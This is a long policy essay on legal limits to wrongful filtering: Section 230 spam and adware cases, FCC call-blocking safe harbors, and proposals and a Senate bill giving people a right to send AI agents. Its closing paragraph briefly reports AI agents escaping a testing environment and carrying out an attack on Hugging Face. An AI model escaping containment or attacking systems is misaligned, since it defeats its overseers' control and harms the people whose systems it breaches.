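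Suspending submitters needs more care, because a benefits applicant might lose her rent, whereas a platform's user loses a service. The EU's Court of Justice set a useful limit in Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a case about a man who had sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the authority could not treat the complaints as excessive based on their number alone. It had to show an abusive intention, and could then charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, giving its reasons.

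### Bulk abuse and faulty agents

Suppose a woman's agent crashes while applying for housing benefit and sends the same form 40 times, while a company files 5,000 applications, 3,000 of them worthless. If the office looked only at the share of useless submissions, the woman would seem worse, at 97.5% against the company's 60%. Counting distinct claims corrects this, because software can merge her 40 forms into one valid claim for a caseworker to read once, while the company has made 3,000 bad claims.

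A warning before any penalty also helps the office tell the cases apart, because the woman can fix or replace her agent, while a company that profits from volume will probably carry on. The office should send the warning to the person as well as the agent, since a faulty agent might never pass it on.

Only confirmed abuse should count toward a penalty. YouTube temporarily disabled Channel 781's entire account days before a local election because the station's three notices against it counted as strikes, although no court had found any infringement. An office that suspended people after three detector flags would make a similar mistake. A detector that misreads someone's style once is likely to do it again, so the three flags might be the same error repeated. Unless the office verified who had sent each message, a rival could also get someone suspended by sending junk in their name.

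Sometimes the applicant isn't the one who made the mistake. If a commercial agent invents the same false income figure for 1,000 clients, the office should pursue the provider and let the clients correct their forms. In the counter-notice case, the copyright owner is likewise suing the lawyer who filed the papers. Goldman welcomes the possibility that lawyers will be more careful but warns that the risk of liability may lead people to accept bogus takedowns. Providers could similarly stop filing difficult claims for poor clients if every error cost them money. A penalty for submitting the same false figure after a warning would leave them free to take on hard cases.

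## What happens when the law protects the filter itself?

Two American rules protect a company when its filter blocks something it should have let through, whereas copyright law and the Digital Services Act penalize people who misuse a complaint procedure. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 covers online services and makers of filtering software, and requires little more than good faith. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, protects carriers that block suspected robocalls, but only if they help callers they block by mistake.

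### Section 230(c)(2)

Congress wrote Section 230 after rulings by two New York courts made it legally safer for an online service not to filter at all. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not screen what it carried, was not responsible for other people's material. In 1995 a state court held that Prodigy, which did screen its message boards, was responsible for the offensive posts it missed.

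Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" that acts voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable." Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects anyone who gives other people the technical means to restrict such material, as antivirus companies do. Its text doesn't mention good faith. Congress was worried about material that got through, but the protection also applies when a filter wrongly blocks material.

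Neither part requires a company to tell a sender it blocked something, give a reason, hear an appeal or measure its mistakes. The subsection comes close to an immunity because good faith is its only real limit.

The first important test was the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed software that showed them ads. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango alleged that customers who clicked "Allow" still couldn't install its programs, whereas other security companies let users ignore their warnings.

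In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.*, Kaspersky won under part (B). The judges held that it provided an interactive computer service because its customers' software fetched updates from its servers. They didn't have to decide whether Zango's programs were really objectionable, because Zango had not properly raised the point. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned of "serious problems" if makers of blocking software had free license to block whatever they liked.

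Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit limited this protection in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Both companies sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of "potentially unwanted programs" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and its software began blocking Enigma's most popular products. The court held, two to one, that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute does not mention competitors and, in her view, only Congress could narrow it.

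An early version of the opinion said that a filter must judge material by its content, not by who produced it. Eric Goldman objected that this would rule out sender reputation scores and blocks on repeat offenders and network addresses. The judges dropped the sentence three months later (Tushnet, 2020, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*). If it had stayed, a platform that blocked everything from one abusive bulk filer would have risked losing its legal protection.

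The lawsuit continued without section 230. A trial judge dismissed it on the merits in 2021 (Goldman, 2021, *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*). In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of it, holding that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim that the other side may disprove.

### Republican emails in the spam folder

The most closely watched test of good faith was a lawsuit over Gmail's spam filter. The Republican National Committee (RNC) sends bulk fundraising emails to people who have signed up for them. In December 2021, it noticed that far more of these emails were landing in Gmail users' spam folders at the end of the month, its best time for donations, and the pattern repeated month after month. The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Google was suppressing its emails for political reasons and had cost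 it hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case in August 2023, in a ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*. He held that Google could reasonably find bulk marketing emails objectionable even if the recipients had once asked for them. He called the question of good faith close, and weighed several pieces of evidence:

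- A university study had found that Gmail labeled 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam, but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. The study's authors saw no reason to believe that this was deliberate, and Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way. Gmail's filter also reacted faster to what users did with their emails, which suggested that users had caused the difference.
- Google had talked with the RNC for almost a year, offered explanations and given its staff a training session. Some of the advice had improved delivery, though it didn't solve the problem at the end of the month.
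- The RNC had sent two batches of emails that differed only in their donation links. One batch arrived normally, and nearly all of the other went to spam. If Google had been targeting the RNC, Calabretta reasoned, it would have stopped both.

The judge decided this before discovery, the exchange of evidence, so Google avoided most of the cost of a lawsuit. Goldman (2023) emphasized this benefit in *Section 230 Protects Gmail’s Spam Filter*.

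The RNC tried again with new allegations that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more emails before the November election, and that its rate of spam complaints was within Google's suggested limits. In July 2024 Calabretta ruled that the timing, with no clear explanation for the monthly pattern, made bad faith plausible enough to keep Google from relying on part (A) at that stage. Part (B) didn't help Google either, because on the RNC's account Google had made filtering decisions rather than just giving users a tool.

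The district judge still dismissed the case because the RNC had no valid claim under California law. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (January 2026) without mentioning section 230. The judges reasoned that Google provides spam filtering as a service to Gmail users, and that the RNC wasn't a Gmail user. They also refused to impose a duty of care toward senders, partly because it might deter useful filtering. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, so it leaves open what counts as bad faith.

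The RNC lost its suit against Google because Google owed it nothing. Goldman and Jess Miers reviewed 62 US court opinions about closed accounts and removed content, and the online services won, according to Santa Clara University. But a benefits office owes every applicant a decision. If Congress gave such offices the same protection as Gmail, an applicant with a valid claim could lose it unless she could prove the office acted in bad faith.

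Some institutions might already try to use section 230(c)(2). After Zango, a journal or employer that takes submissions through its own website could argue that it provides an interactive computer service. But the subsection protects decisions to restrict access to material, and a court could well treat an employer's refusal to consider a job applicant as a different act.

### What good faith can and cannot police

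A good-faith test can be used to identify blocking motivated by spite, rivalry or political targeting. Under Enigma, an online store could not rely on section 230(c)(2) in the western states if it blocked a competitor's AI agent to protect its own shopping assistant. The competitor would still need a valid claim, since losing the protection doesn't oblige the store to let anyone in.

A good-faith test offers no remedy when an institution honestly uses a filter that works badly. In the Gmail case, the filter treated two nearly identical emails in opposite ways. This looked arbitrary, which counted in Google's favor because it made political targeting less likely. An applicant whose letter a detector misreads for no good reason would have the same difficulty, because the more random an error is, the harder it is to show a bad motive.

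Bias can also enter a filter unintentionally. If Gmail's users caused the difference between the parties, nobody at Google had to intend it. An office that trained its filter on its caseworkers' past rejections could similarly reproduce their habits, and everyone involved could honestly deny prejudice.

Motive is also hard to prove from outside the institution. The RNC had months of data, an email provider, a marketing firm and enough messages to run an experiment, and it still needed a suspicious coincidence to get past the good-faith test. A woman who applies once for housing benefit has only one letter, so she can't show a pattern.

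The test did give Google some reason to communicate, since Calabretta noted that courts assessing good faith look at whether a service engaged with the sender. But that encourages a company to talk to senders who can reach someone there, and it doesn't require the company to fix the problem. The RNC first complained in December 2021 and says the diversions ended about ten months later.

In *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, Goldman argues that courts should not examine motive when they judge this kind of filtering. He says almost any maker of spam or adware can claim to compete with the company that blocked it, and some real competitors deserve blocking because they sell programs that scare people into paying for protection they don't need. He predicted that security companies would spend more time documenting their decisions, let doubtful programs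 through to avoid lawsuits, and pay to defend cases they would eventually win. He sees little need for courts to intervene, because users who dislike what a security program blocks can uninstall it.

The 2024 Gmail ruling gave Goldman a better example than Enigma had. In *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, he complained that an unproven theory could now defeat the good-faith defense at the start of a case, when dismissal helps the defendant most. After the appeal failed, he added in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) that every spam filter is biased because its purpose is to choose between messages.

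Goldman's argument is strong for filters that people choose for themselves, but weaker at a benefits office. Applicants can't uninstall the office's filter, and the extra caution and paperwork that Goldman counts as drawbacks would protect them. Nobody seems to have measured whether security companies blocked less after the Enigma decision.

Goldman's point about litigation costs does apply to institutions. A judge can rarely decide early in a case why a company blocked something, but an office's records usually show whether it sent a notice or answered an objection within ten days. A safe harbor based on such recorded steps could therefore get an honest institution out of a lawsuit quickly, as Goldman wants, and still take the quality of its filtering into account.

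### The safe harbor for blocking phone calls

Unlike Gmail, telephone companies must generally complete every call, so a carrier that blocked a lawful call could break federal law. The FCC loosened this rule in 2017, when it let carriers block calls that appeared to come from numbers nobody could legitimately be using, such as invalid or unassigned ones. In 2019 it also let them block calls by default using "reasonable analytics," meaning software that looks for signs of unwanted calls, as long as customers could opt out.

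Carriers wanted assurance that they would not be liable for mistakenly blocking wanted calls. The TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls, required the FCC to create a safe harbor and to ensure that people had effective redress. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020) set out the terms.

Suppose a clinic phones 300 patients in a morning with their test results, and a carrier's software mistakes the burst of short calls for a scam. The carrier is protected if it meets these conditions:

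- Its analytics are reasonable, and it applies them without discriminating or favoring its own business.
- The analytics take account of caller authentication wherever that is available. Under the system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature vouching for the caller's number.
- Its customers can opt out of the blocking and pay no separate charge for it.
- It publishes a single contact point where callers can report mistakes free of charge.
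- It investigates good-faith complaints and resolves them within a reasonable time.
- If the clinic makes a credible claim and the carrier agrees that it should not have blocked the calls, it promptly stops blocking that number.

Every carrier that blocks calls must provide a contact point and handle complaints, whether or not it wants the safe harbor. A carrier that ignores these duties breaks a rule and also loses its protection. This avoids the weakness that the Cox decision exposed in copyright law, where providers had less reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions once their underlying liability had shrunk.

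The FCC requires all carriers to make every reasonable effort not to block calls from emergency centers and government emergency numbers. It also said carriers should never block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful, because 911 centers are better placed than a carrier's filter to handle unwanted calls. But it refused to create a list of critical numbers carriers could never block, because it thought the list would probably do more harm than good.

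The protection covers only liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules for failing to complete a call. If the clinic had a contract with the carrier, the safe harbor would not stop a lawsuit for breaching it.

The FCC's treatment of caller authentication is a useful comparison for AI agents that sign their requests. Many small carriers ran older networks that could not carry the signatures, so the FCC did not let carriers block a call solely because of its authentication status. Carriers can still block unsigned calls on other grounds and keep their liability protection, because otherwise scammers would route their calls through the old networks. A benefits office could likewise treat a valid signature as one piece of evidence without shutting out people whose software can't provide one.

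A second safe harbor lets a carrier block all calls from another phone company that keeps passing on illegal ones. The FCC must first notify that company, which then has 48 hours to effectively reduce the illegal traffic. Before blocking, the carrier must tell the FCC what it plans to do and why. The FCC accepted that some legal calls would be lost. An institution that blocked every user of a badly run AI agent service would also turn away innocent people, so it makes sense for someone other than the institution to identify the service and give it a chance to fix the problem.

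### Telling the caller

A contact point helps only callers who know that they were blocked and by whom. In December 2020 the FCC ordered carriers to notify the caller's system immediately when their analytics block a call. For internet-based calls, the notice had to be one of two numeric codes, 607 or 608. After USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, asked the FCC to reconsider, it temporarily allowed code 603 as well in 2021. Code 603 means "Decline", and a caller's system can also receive it when a person rejects a call.

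The clinic therefore might not be able to tell whether a filter blocked its call or the patient was busy. Even code 608 usually failed to identify the carrier responsible, because carriers left out optional data that would have named it. TCN, which makes call center software, told the FCC that companies like it needed 10 to 20 hours to trace one wrongful block and report it to the right carrier. At $30 an hour, that is $300 to $600, so a small clinic would rarely find it worthwhile to complain about a few lost calls. If the notice named the carrier and the task took half an hour, complaining would cost $15.

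In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), the FCC made 603+, a newer code the industry had defined in 2022, the only one carriers may use when they block calls based on analytics. The code carries the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for disputing the decision. The FCC also required every carrier along the route to pass it back to the caller. Carriers had to comply by 25 March 2026, according to CompliancePoint's *SIP 603+*, more than five years after the FCC first required immediate notice.

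The rollout was uneven. Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ rollout* announced that the carrier would pass the codes to its customers in phases from 3 March. According to Twilio's *Elastic SIP Trunking* (2026), customers of one of its calling services would start receiving the code's attached explanation on 23 April, four weeks after the deadline.

Some callers still learn little or nothing. When a call crosses an older network, 603+ is converted into a plain code that can lose the details. The rule also doesn't cover calls that a phone app stops, or calls that get through with a "Spam Likely" label, which may discourage a patient from answering. The FCC expected high-volume callers to adapt their equipment to read the text, but a person phoning from home is unlikely to see it.

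The 2025 order also required all carriers to block numbers on a reasonable "do-not-originate" list, which covers invalid and unused numbers and those whose owners only receive calls. Carriers need not send the 603+ code for these blocks, so a business whose new number is still on an outdated list gets no explanation. One industry group asked the FCC to extend a safe harbor to this blocking too. The FCC declined because it was unclear what liability a carrier would face, and it knew of no carrier that had faced any since 2017.

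Industry guidelines now fill in what the FCC left vague. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), adopted in April, repeat the FCC's rule that a caller must get a status update within 24 hours. They also set targets of two business days for deciding ordinary complaints and one day for critical ones, such as those about a blocked fraud alert or urgent medical notice. Participating companies commit to meeting those times for at least 95% of qualifying requests. The companies should not charge a fee, require an account or try to sell the caller anything.

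Companies may refuse requests they consider bad faith, such as repeated complaints when nothing has changed. But they should tell the caller which requirement the request failed to meet, so that an honest caller can correct a mistake and try again. Businesses may also register their numbers in advance, which could help resolve a later complaint faster. Registration is optional and will probably help large callers more than a small clinic that doesn't know about it.

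The guidelines are voluntary, and the company that blocked the call, or its analytics vendor, decides the complaint. The filter may also block the number again if new evidence of nuisance calls appears. The clinic's calls might trigger another block every time test results are due.

The rules may change again. In October 2025 the FCC proposed in *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) that blocking software take account of whether a call comes from abroad. This could stop more scams, but it could also make carriers more likely to block a hospital or relative calling from another country. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that the FCC also asked whether to drop its older rules permitting some blocking, because newer rules will make the same blocking compulsory. None of the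 proposals it lists would cut the duties that help wrongly blocked callers. The last comments were due in February 2026.

### How many lawful calls do carriers block?

Lawful callers have complained to the FCC for years. The American Bankers Association, whose members phone customers about suspected fraud, joined other business groups in supporting 603+ and asked for it within six months instead of twelve. NORC, a research organization that conducts surveys, also pressed for a single code soon. Wrongful blocking harms large organizations enough that they lobby about it, but their complaints don't show how common it is, and callers have a commercial interest in reaching people who may not want to hear from them.

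The FCC has better numbers on the harm from unwanted calls that get through than on the harm from wanted calls that are blocked. Its 2025 order cites $850 million in reported losses to phone fraud in 2023 and an estimate that illegal and unwanted calls cost Americans $13.5 billion a year. The FCC reasoned that blocking even a small share of these calls would justify the modest expense to carriers, though it admitted that it lacked specific cost data. It gave no estimate for the cost of wanted calls that never arrive. FCC staff published reports on call blocking in 2020 and 2021, but they relied on information from the industry and the public, not on an audit of blocked calls.

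The industry's 95% target measures how quickly carriers decide complaints, so it doesn't show how many lawful calls they block. Suppose a carrier blocks a million calls in a month, receives 200 complaints and decides 190 of them within two days. It meets the target whether 1,000 or 200,000 of the blocked calls were lawful. Carriers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many complaints they receive and uphold, but those figures would still omit callers who never noticed a block.

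A better measure would start from calls known to be lawful. A clinic, a bank and a school could place test calls to volunteers on each network and record which ones failed to ring. Like the tests in which researchers posted lawful texts and then complained about them, this would measure the error rate without relying on anyone to object to a blocked call. Staff at a benefits office could run the same test by submitting valid applications under invented names and checking which ones the filter discards.

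### Which model limits wrongful exclusion better?

| | Section 230(c)(2) | FCC call blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the sender without the protection | Usually none | Complete the call |
| Main condition | Good faith, in part (A) only | Reasonable analytics and working redress |
| Notice to the sender | Not required | Code 603+ for analytics-based blocks |
| Way to object | Not required | Free contact point, status within 24 hours |
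| What a dispute turns on | Motive | Reasonableness and records |

The FCC's model is better suited to institutions that owe people a hearing because it can correct a mistake whatever the cause, while section 230(c)(2) gives the sender no remedy unless she can show a bad motive. It may also be much faster. The phone industry aims to settle most complaints in two days, while the RNC, by its own account, waited about ten months for its emails to arrive normally, though the causes of its problem remain disputed. The case for the FCC's model rests on its design, since nobody has shown that carriers make fewer mistakes because of the FCC's conditions.

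Copying the carriers' safe harbor unchanged would leave gaps at a benefits office. A carrier filters calls for a customer who can opt out and ask for a list of blocked calls, so either the caller or the customer might notice a mistake. The office filters its own mail and nobody there is waiting for the woman's application, so only she would notice if it were blocked. A technical code would be useless to her, so the office would have to send a message she can understand. The "reasonable analytics" standard also sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a carrier to test its filter on known lawful calls.

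The costs are different too. Carriers had to change how equipment across thousands of networks exchanged codes, and they disagreed for years about which code to use. An office that already has an applicant's address can send her a notice for almost nothing. Its main expense would be the staff who review objections, and each review costs the office the $15 it saved by not reading the application.

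Notice also helps abusers. A robocaller who receives "Network Blocked" can switch numbers, and someone who submits junk applications can reword them after learning that their wording triggered a filter. The office can limit this by naming the rule an application broke and inviting a correction, without disclosing the detector's score or the phrases that triggered it. Some abusers will still learn from the notices, so the office will have to read more junk applications.

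Section 230(c)(2) remains a sensible model where the sender has no right to be heard. An email service that had to notify every spammer and review every objection would spend much of its effort on people its users want to avoid. A magazine that invites stories from human authors could reasonably ask for similar protection when it rejects stories it honestly believes a machine wrote, although a short note giving that reason would help an author it rejected by mistake.

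## Should people have a right to send an AI agent in their place?

A benefits office owes a decision to anyone who applies for housing benefit, but it might still require applicants to fill in the form themselves. If that requirement is reasonable, the office doesn't wrong an applicant by blocking their AI agent, and a safe harbor only has to address filters that also block people who fill in the form themselves. If applicants are entitled to use an agent, blocking it wrongfully excludes them, even when the filter correctly identifies the agent.

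Researchers have proposed three answers. They write mainly about commercial websites, so their arguments need testing before anyone applies them to a court or a benefits claim.

### A presumption of access

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that someone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, meaning one that can prove it has her authorization. Their main reason is that the agent exercises a right its user already holds, rather than a right of its own, much as a surrogate in a hospital exercises the authority of a patient who cannot decide. They also compare the agent to a web browser, arguing that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, so it shouldn't object if she prefers an agent.

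A website might reply that it already forbids customers from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for her own account, whereas an agent would never have been a customer.

Under this presumption, agents must identify themselves, and websites must disclose which agents they restrict and why. A website may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete risk, and must have evidence of that risk from incidents or safety tests. The restriction must reduce the risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy are acceptable reasons, but protecting the site's own competing agent is not.

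The browser comparison is convincing for tasks the user could have done by hand. The hospital comparison is weaker because a surrogate is an identifiable person who can answer for bad decisions. An agent cannot answer for its decisions, so its user or the company that provides it has to.

### Exactly the user's access

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that an agent inherit its user's access, "no more, no less." The agent could read any site the user can read for free, and the user's paid subscriptions would cover it too. Neither the user nor the agent could copy a million pages for resale. Websites would limit how fast agents can make requests and block only those that behave maliciously.

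An agent would label each request with what the agent is, whom it represents and the purpose of the request. A cryptographic signature would confirm which company operates the agent. The signature cannot confirm that a request labeled "personal use" is personal, so a website would still have to watch for agents that use that label to collect data in bulk.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to American anti-hacking law. Wu, a lawyer, wants courts to presume that an agent's provider shares the user's authorization while the agent is doing a task for her. The presumption would end if the provider used her session for its own projects. Unlike the appeals court's reasoning in Amazon v. Perplexity, this rule wouldn't depend on which computer the agent runs on. Websites could still close accounts, sue for breach of contract and block agents technically,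 so the rule would protect the user from hacking claims but wouldn't require websites to admit her agent.

### Weighing delegation against the platform's interests

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) asks who should control the use of agents if the goal is to encourage everyone to invest. In a hypothetical example, a developer must spend $1 million to adapt a shopping agent to one marketplace, where it will earn $1.6 million. After that, the marketplace can threaten to block the agent unless it receives half of the earnings. The developer would agree, because $800,000 is better than nothing. But a developer who expects this won't adapt the agent, because doing so would lose $200,000 overall. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

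An unconditional right to use agents would remove the threat but lead developers to spend too little on preventing security breaches, because much of the cost of a breach falls on the marketplace and its other customers.

Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A website could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met a verifiable standard on matters such as user consent, request rates, record keeping and security. It could still refuse agents that did not meet the standard. The standard would be light for comparing products and strict for payments or legal submissions, and permission for one task would not extend to another.

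In their simulation of online shopping, giving the platform full control wasted 20.2% of the potential economic value, and certification cut the waste to 9.6%. They chose the inputs to illustrate the theory, so these figures are not estimates for any real company. Nearly all of the simulated gain came from more investment in agents, and very little came from lower risk. The model therefore supports giving developers assured access more than it supports expecting certification to make agents safe.

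Someone also has to certify the agents. Platforms know their own systems best but may favor their own agents, and governments may update standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight when a platform competes with the agents it judges.

Much of the economic argument does not apply to a benefits office, because it sells no competing agent and cannot bargain for a share of the woman's housing benefit. It also has no owner's right to choose its customers. But agents could still put other applicants' data at risk, and they would still take up staff time.

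### Four hard cases

The table applies the three proposals to four situations, most of them far from the commercial websites their authors had in mind.

| Situation | Pattison and colleagues | Bandara and colleagues | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Refuse, as an exceptional human-only setting | Admit, if the rule applies literally | Unclear, because the standard tests safety |
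| Exam | Refuse, for the same reason | Admit, if the rule applies literally | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Disabled person's benefits claim | Admit | Admit wherever he could apply himself | Admit if the agent meets a strict standard |
| Thousands of price checks an hour | Restrict by the mildest means that works | Limit the rate | Suspend the agent if it exceeds its limit |

An employer interviews a candidate to find out about her, so an AI agent that answered for her would defeat the purpose. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already recognizes acts that nobody can delegate, such as voting or swearing to what one saw. A right to send an AI agent needs the same exception. One test is whether the institution would accept a competent human representative for the same step. If so, it needs a separate reason to refuse an AI agent. An employer wouldn't interview a candidate's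 lawyer in her place, so it may refuse her AI agent too.

If a benefits office interviews applicants in person to check their identity, a secure login or a video call could do the same job, and the office would probably let a relative or adviser help with everything else. Requiring everyone to attend is then a friction measure, and the office would struggle to show that nothing milder would work.

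Exams measure what a candidate can do, so an agent may not supply the answers. But examiners often let a disabled candidate dictate to a scribe, who writes down her answers without improving them. An agent could do the scribe's job if the examiner could be sure it did nothing more. Nobody has a reason to stop an agent from registering her for the exam.

The case for delegation is strongest for the man who cannot use a keyboard and fills in forms through an agent. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which also stand between a user and a website. A literal rule of equal access might not help him, because it would give his agent only the access he has in practice, and he cannot use the form. He also needs disability law, which can require an office to change its procedure for him.

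Certification would help him by keeping out agents that might misdescribe his condition. It would also add costs, and the makers of a free agent he runs on his own computer might never apply for a certificate. An applicant who cannot give clear instructions would need a guardian or other human representative, who could decide whether to use an agent.

All three proposals allow limits on excessive price checks, though a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total. A cap of 60 checks an hour would stop an agent that checks a price 3,000 times an hour. But if 50,000 shoppers each have an agent that checks every five minutes, each agent stays under the cap with 12 checks an hour, and the marketplace receives 600,000. The marketplace could charge for heavy use or send agents an alert when the price changes, without turning any shopper away.

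### When everyone uses the rights they have

Volume is also the most serious objection to a general right to send agents. Lawmakers created many entitlements when using them took effort. Suppose a town of 100,000 people receives 200 requests for public records a year, because one resident in 500 makes the effort to ask. If agents make asking effortless and one in 20 does it, the town receives 5,000. Its workload grows 25-fold, even though no resident has exceeded her rights and no agent has more access than its user.

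Wikipedia faced a small version of this problem in March 2026, when an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles. Volunteer reviewers flagged the agent, and Wikipedia banned it after it identified itself as an AI. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

The town's situation is harder, because the extra requests come from people the law was meant to serve. Refusing agents would reduce the number of requests by making people do the paperwork themselves again, which is hardest for those who struggle with it. The town could instead limit the length of requests, publish popular records in advance or ask lawmakers to narrow the entitlement openly.

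The best view combines parts of all three proposals. Refusing an agent wrongs the person it represents if the institution owes her consideration and would accept a human representative for the same step. The institution can justify the refusal by showing a concrete risk that a milder measure would not control. A benefits office that blocks all agents would usually fail this test.

### The AI AGENT Act

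A bill in the US Congress would turn part of this argument into law. On 29 June, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act for comment. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor.

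In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) traces the idea to telephone rules, citing a 1968 decision that let customers attach their own devices to the telephone monopoly's network. Warner's similar 2019 bill for social media would have let users run independent services on top of their feeds, but Congress never passed it.

The June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers consumer-facing platforms that provide communications, retail or information services and had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These services include social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services. Users could appoint an agent to handle purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as if they acted themselves. The platform would have to maintain an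 interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it ran its own agent, it would have to give competing agents an equivalent interface. As in the proposal by Bandara and colleagues, an agent would get no more access than its user has.

The draft also resembles certified delegation. Providers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the interfaces. Agents would have to follow their users' directions, act with reasonable care, keep records and avoid using personal data for advertising. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent met these duties unless someone showed otherwise.

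The example of price checks "thousands of times an hour" comes from *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft by Senator Mark Warner's office. The draft would let a platform set reasonable thresholds for the number of requests and charge for requests above them. The charges would have to be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks, and a provider could ask the FTC to review them.

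### How a platform would refuse an agent

Under the June draft, a platform could block any agent if its provider had not registered, if it had repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent. A separate procedure would cover agents that fail security or privacy standards, such as a shopping agent that stores customers' passwords unencrypted.

1. The marketplace must have set its standards, going no further than reasonably necessary to address a threat, and filed them with the FTC, which publishes them.
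2. It sends the agent's provider a notice explaining why the agent failed.
3. It sends the FTC a report on the basis for the refusal. The report becomes public, without personal information or sensitive business data.
4. The provider has 14 calendar days to fix the fault. The draft puts this number in brackets, which marks it as provisional. The marketplace may keep the agent out until the provider shows that it complies.
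5. The provider may appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the marketplace submitted.

Public standards and reports would help outsiders notice a platform that keeps refusing its rivals' agents. But the draft sets no deadline for the notice, the report or the FTC's decision, while phone carriers have to update a blocked caller within 24 hours. A provider with a sound agent could therefore lose all its customers on that platform for months.

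The draft also doesn't require anyone to tell the agent's users. A shopper might find that her agent has stopped working, and would have to look for the FTC's public report to learn why. She could complain to the FTC that someone had broken the law, but only the provider can formally appeal, and it might not bother if few of its customers use that platform.

The penalties give platforms a strong reason to admit agents. The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule and counts each affected user as a separate violation. The Take It Down Act uses the same enforcement provision, with a maximum of $53,088 per violation. At that rate, a platform that unlawfully blocked an agent with 10,000 users could in theory owe about $531 million. Actual penalties would probably be far lower, but the draft has no safe harbor for a platform that refused in good faith. A platform unsure about an agent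 would therefore lean toward admitting it, just as copyright law leads a host unsure about a file to remove it.

### The introduced bill and its status

The introduced bill probably differs little from the June draft. The Senate's record lists the same length, 25 pages, and the same statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says S. 5051 contains the right to delegate, registration, nondiscriminatory interfaces, per-user penalties and FTC review of refusals. The firm doesn't mention the 14 days, and in one passage it refers to the bill's introduction as a future event, so it may have relied partly on the draft. The bracketed number is the detail most likely to have changed.

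The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in July. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

### Can anyone verify what an agent did?

The bill depends on technology that is only partly ready. Pattison and colleagues think developers can authenticate agents by extending existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one application use an account in another without receiving the password. This makes it feasible to show that a user authorized an agent. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted, or trace a bad outcome to one agent when several worked together. The draft requires records only of an agent's actions, but a user would often need to know the reasons for them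 to tell whether her agent had served someone else.

Goodman doesn't think this is fatal, because a law can force technology to improve if institutions are strong enough to push it. The timetable is still awkward, because the draft gives platforms 120 days after enactment to document their interfaces but gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify or develop the technical standards.

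Enforcement would also depend on the FTC. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman warns that some of the bill's provisions, especially registration, may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. An administration could use the register to favor or punish particular agent companies.

### More ways in for attackers

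Requiring platforms to admit outside agents could give attackers more ways in. Davis Wright Tremaine raises this concern in connection with a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a testing environment and carried out the attack, and the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. The agents broke in through security flaws, so a duty to admit registered agents would not have caused or stopped the attack.

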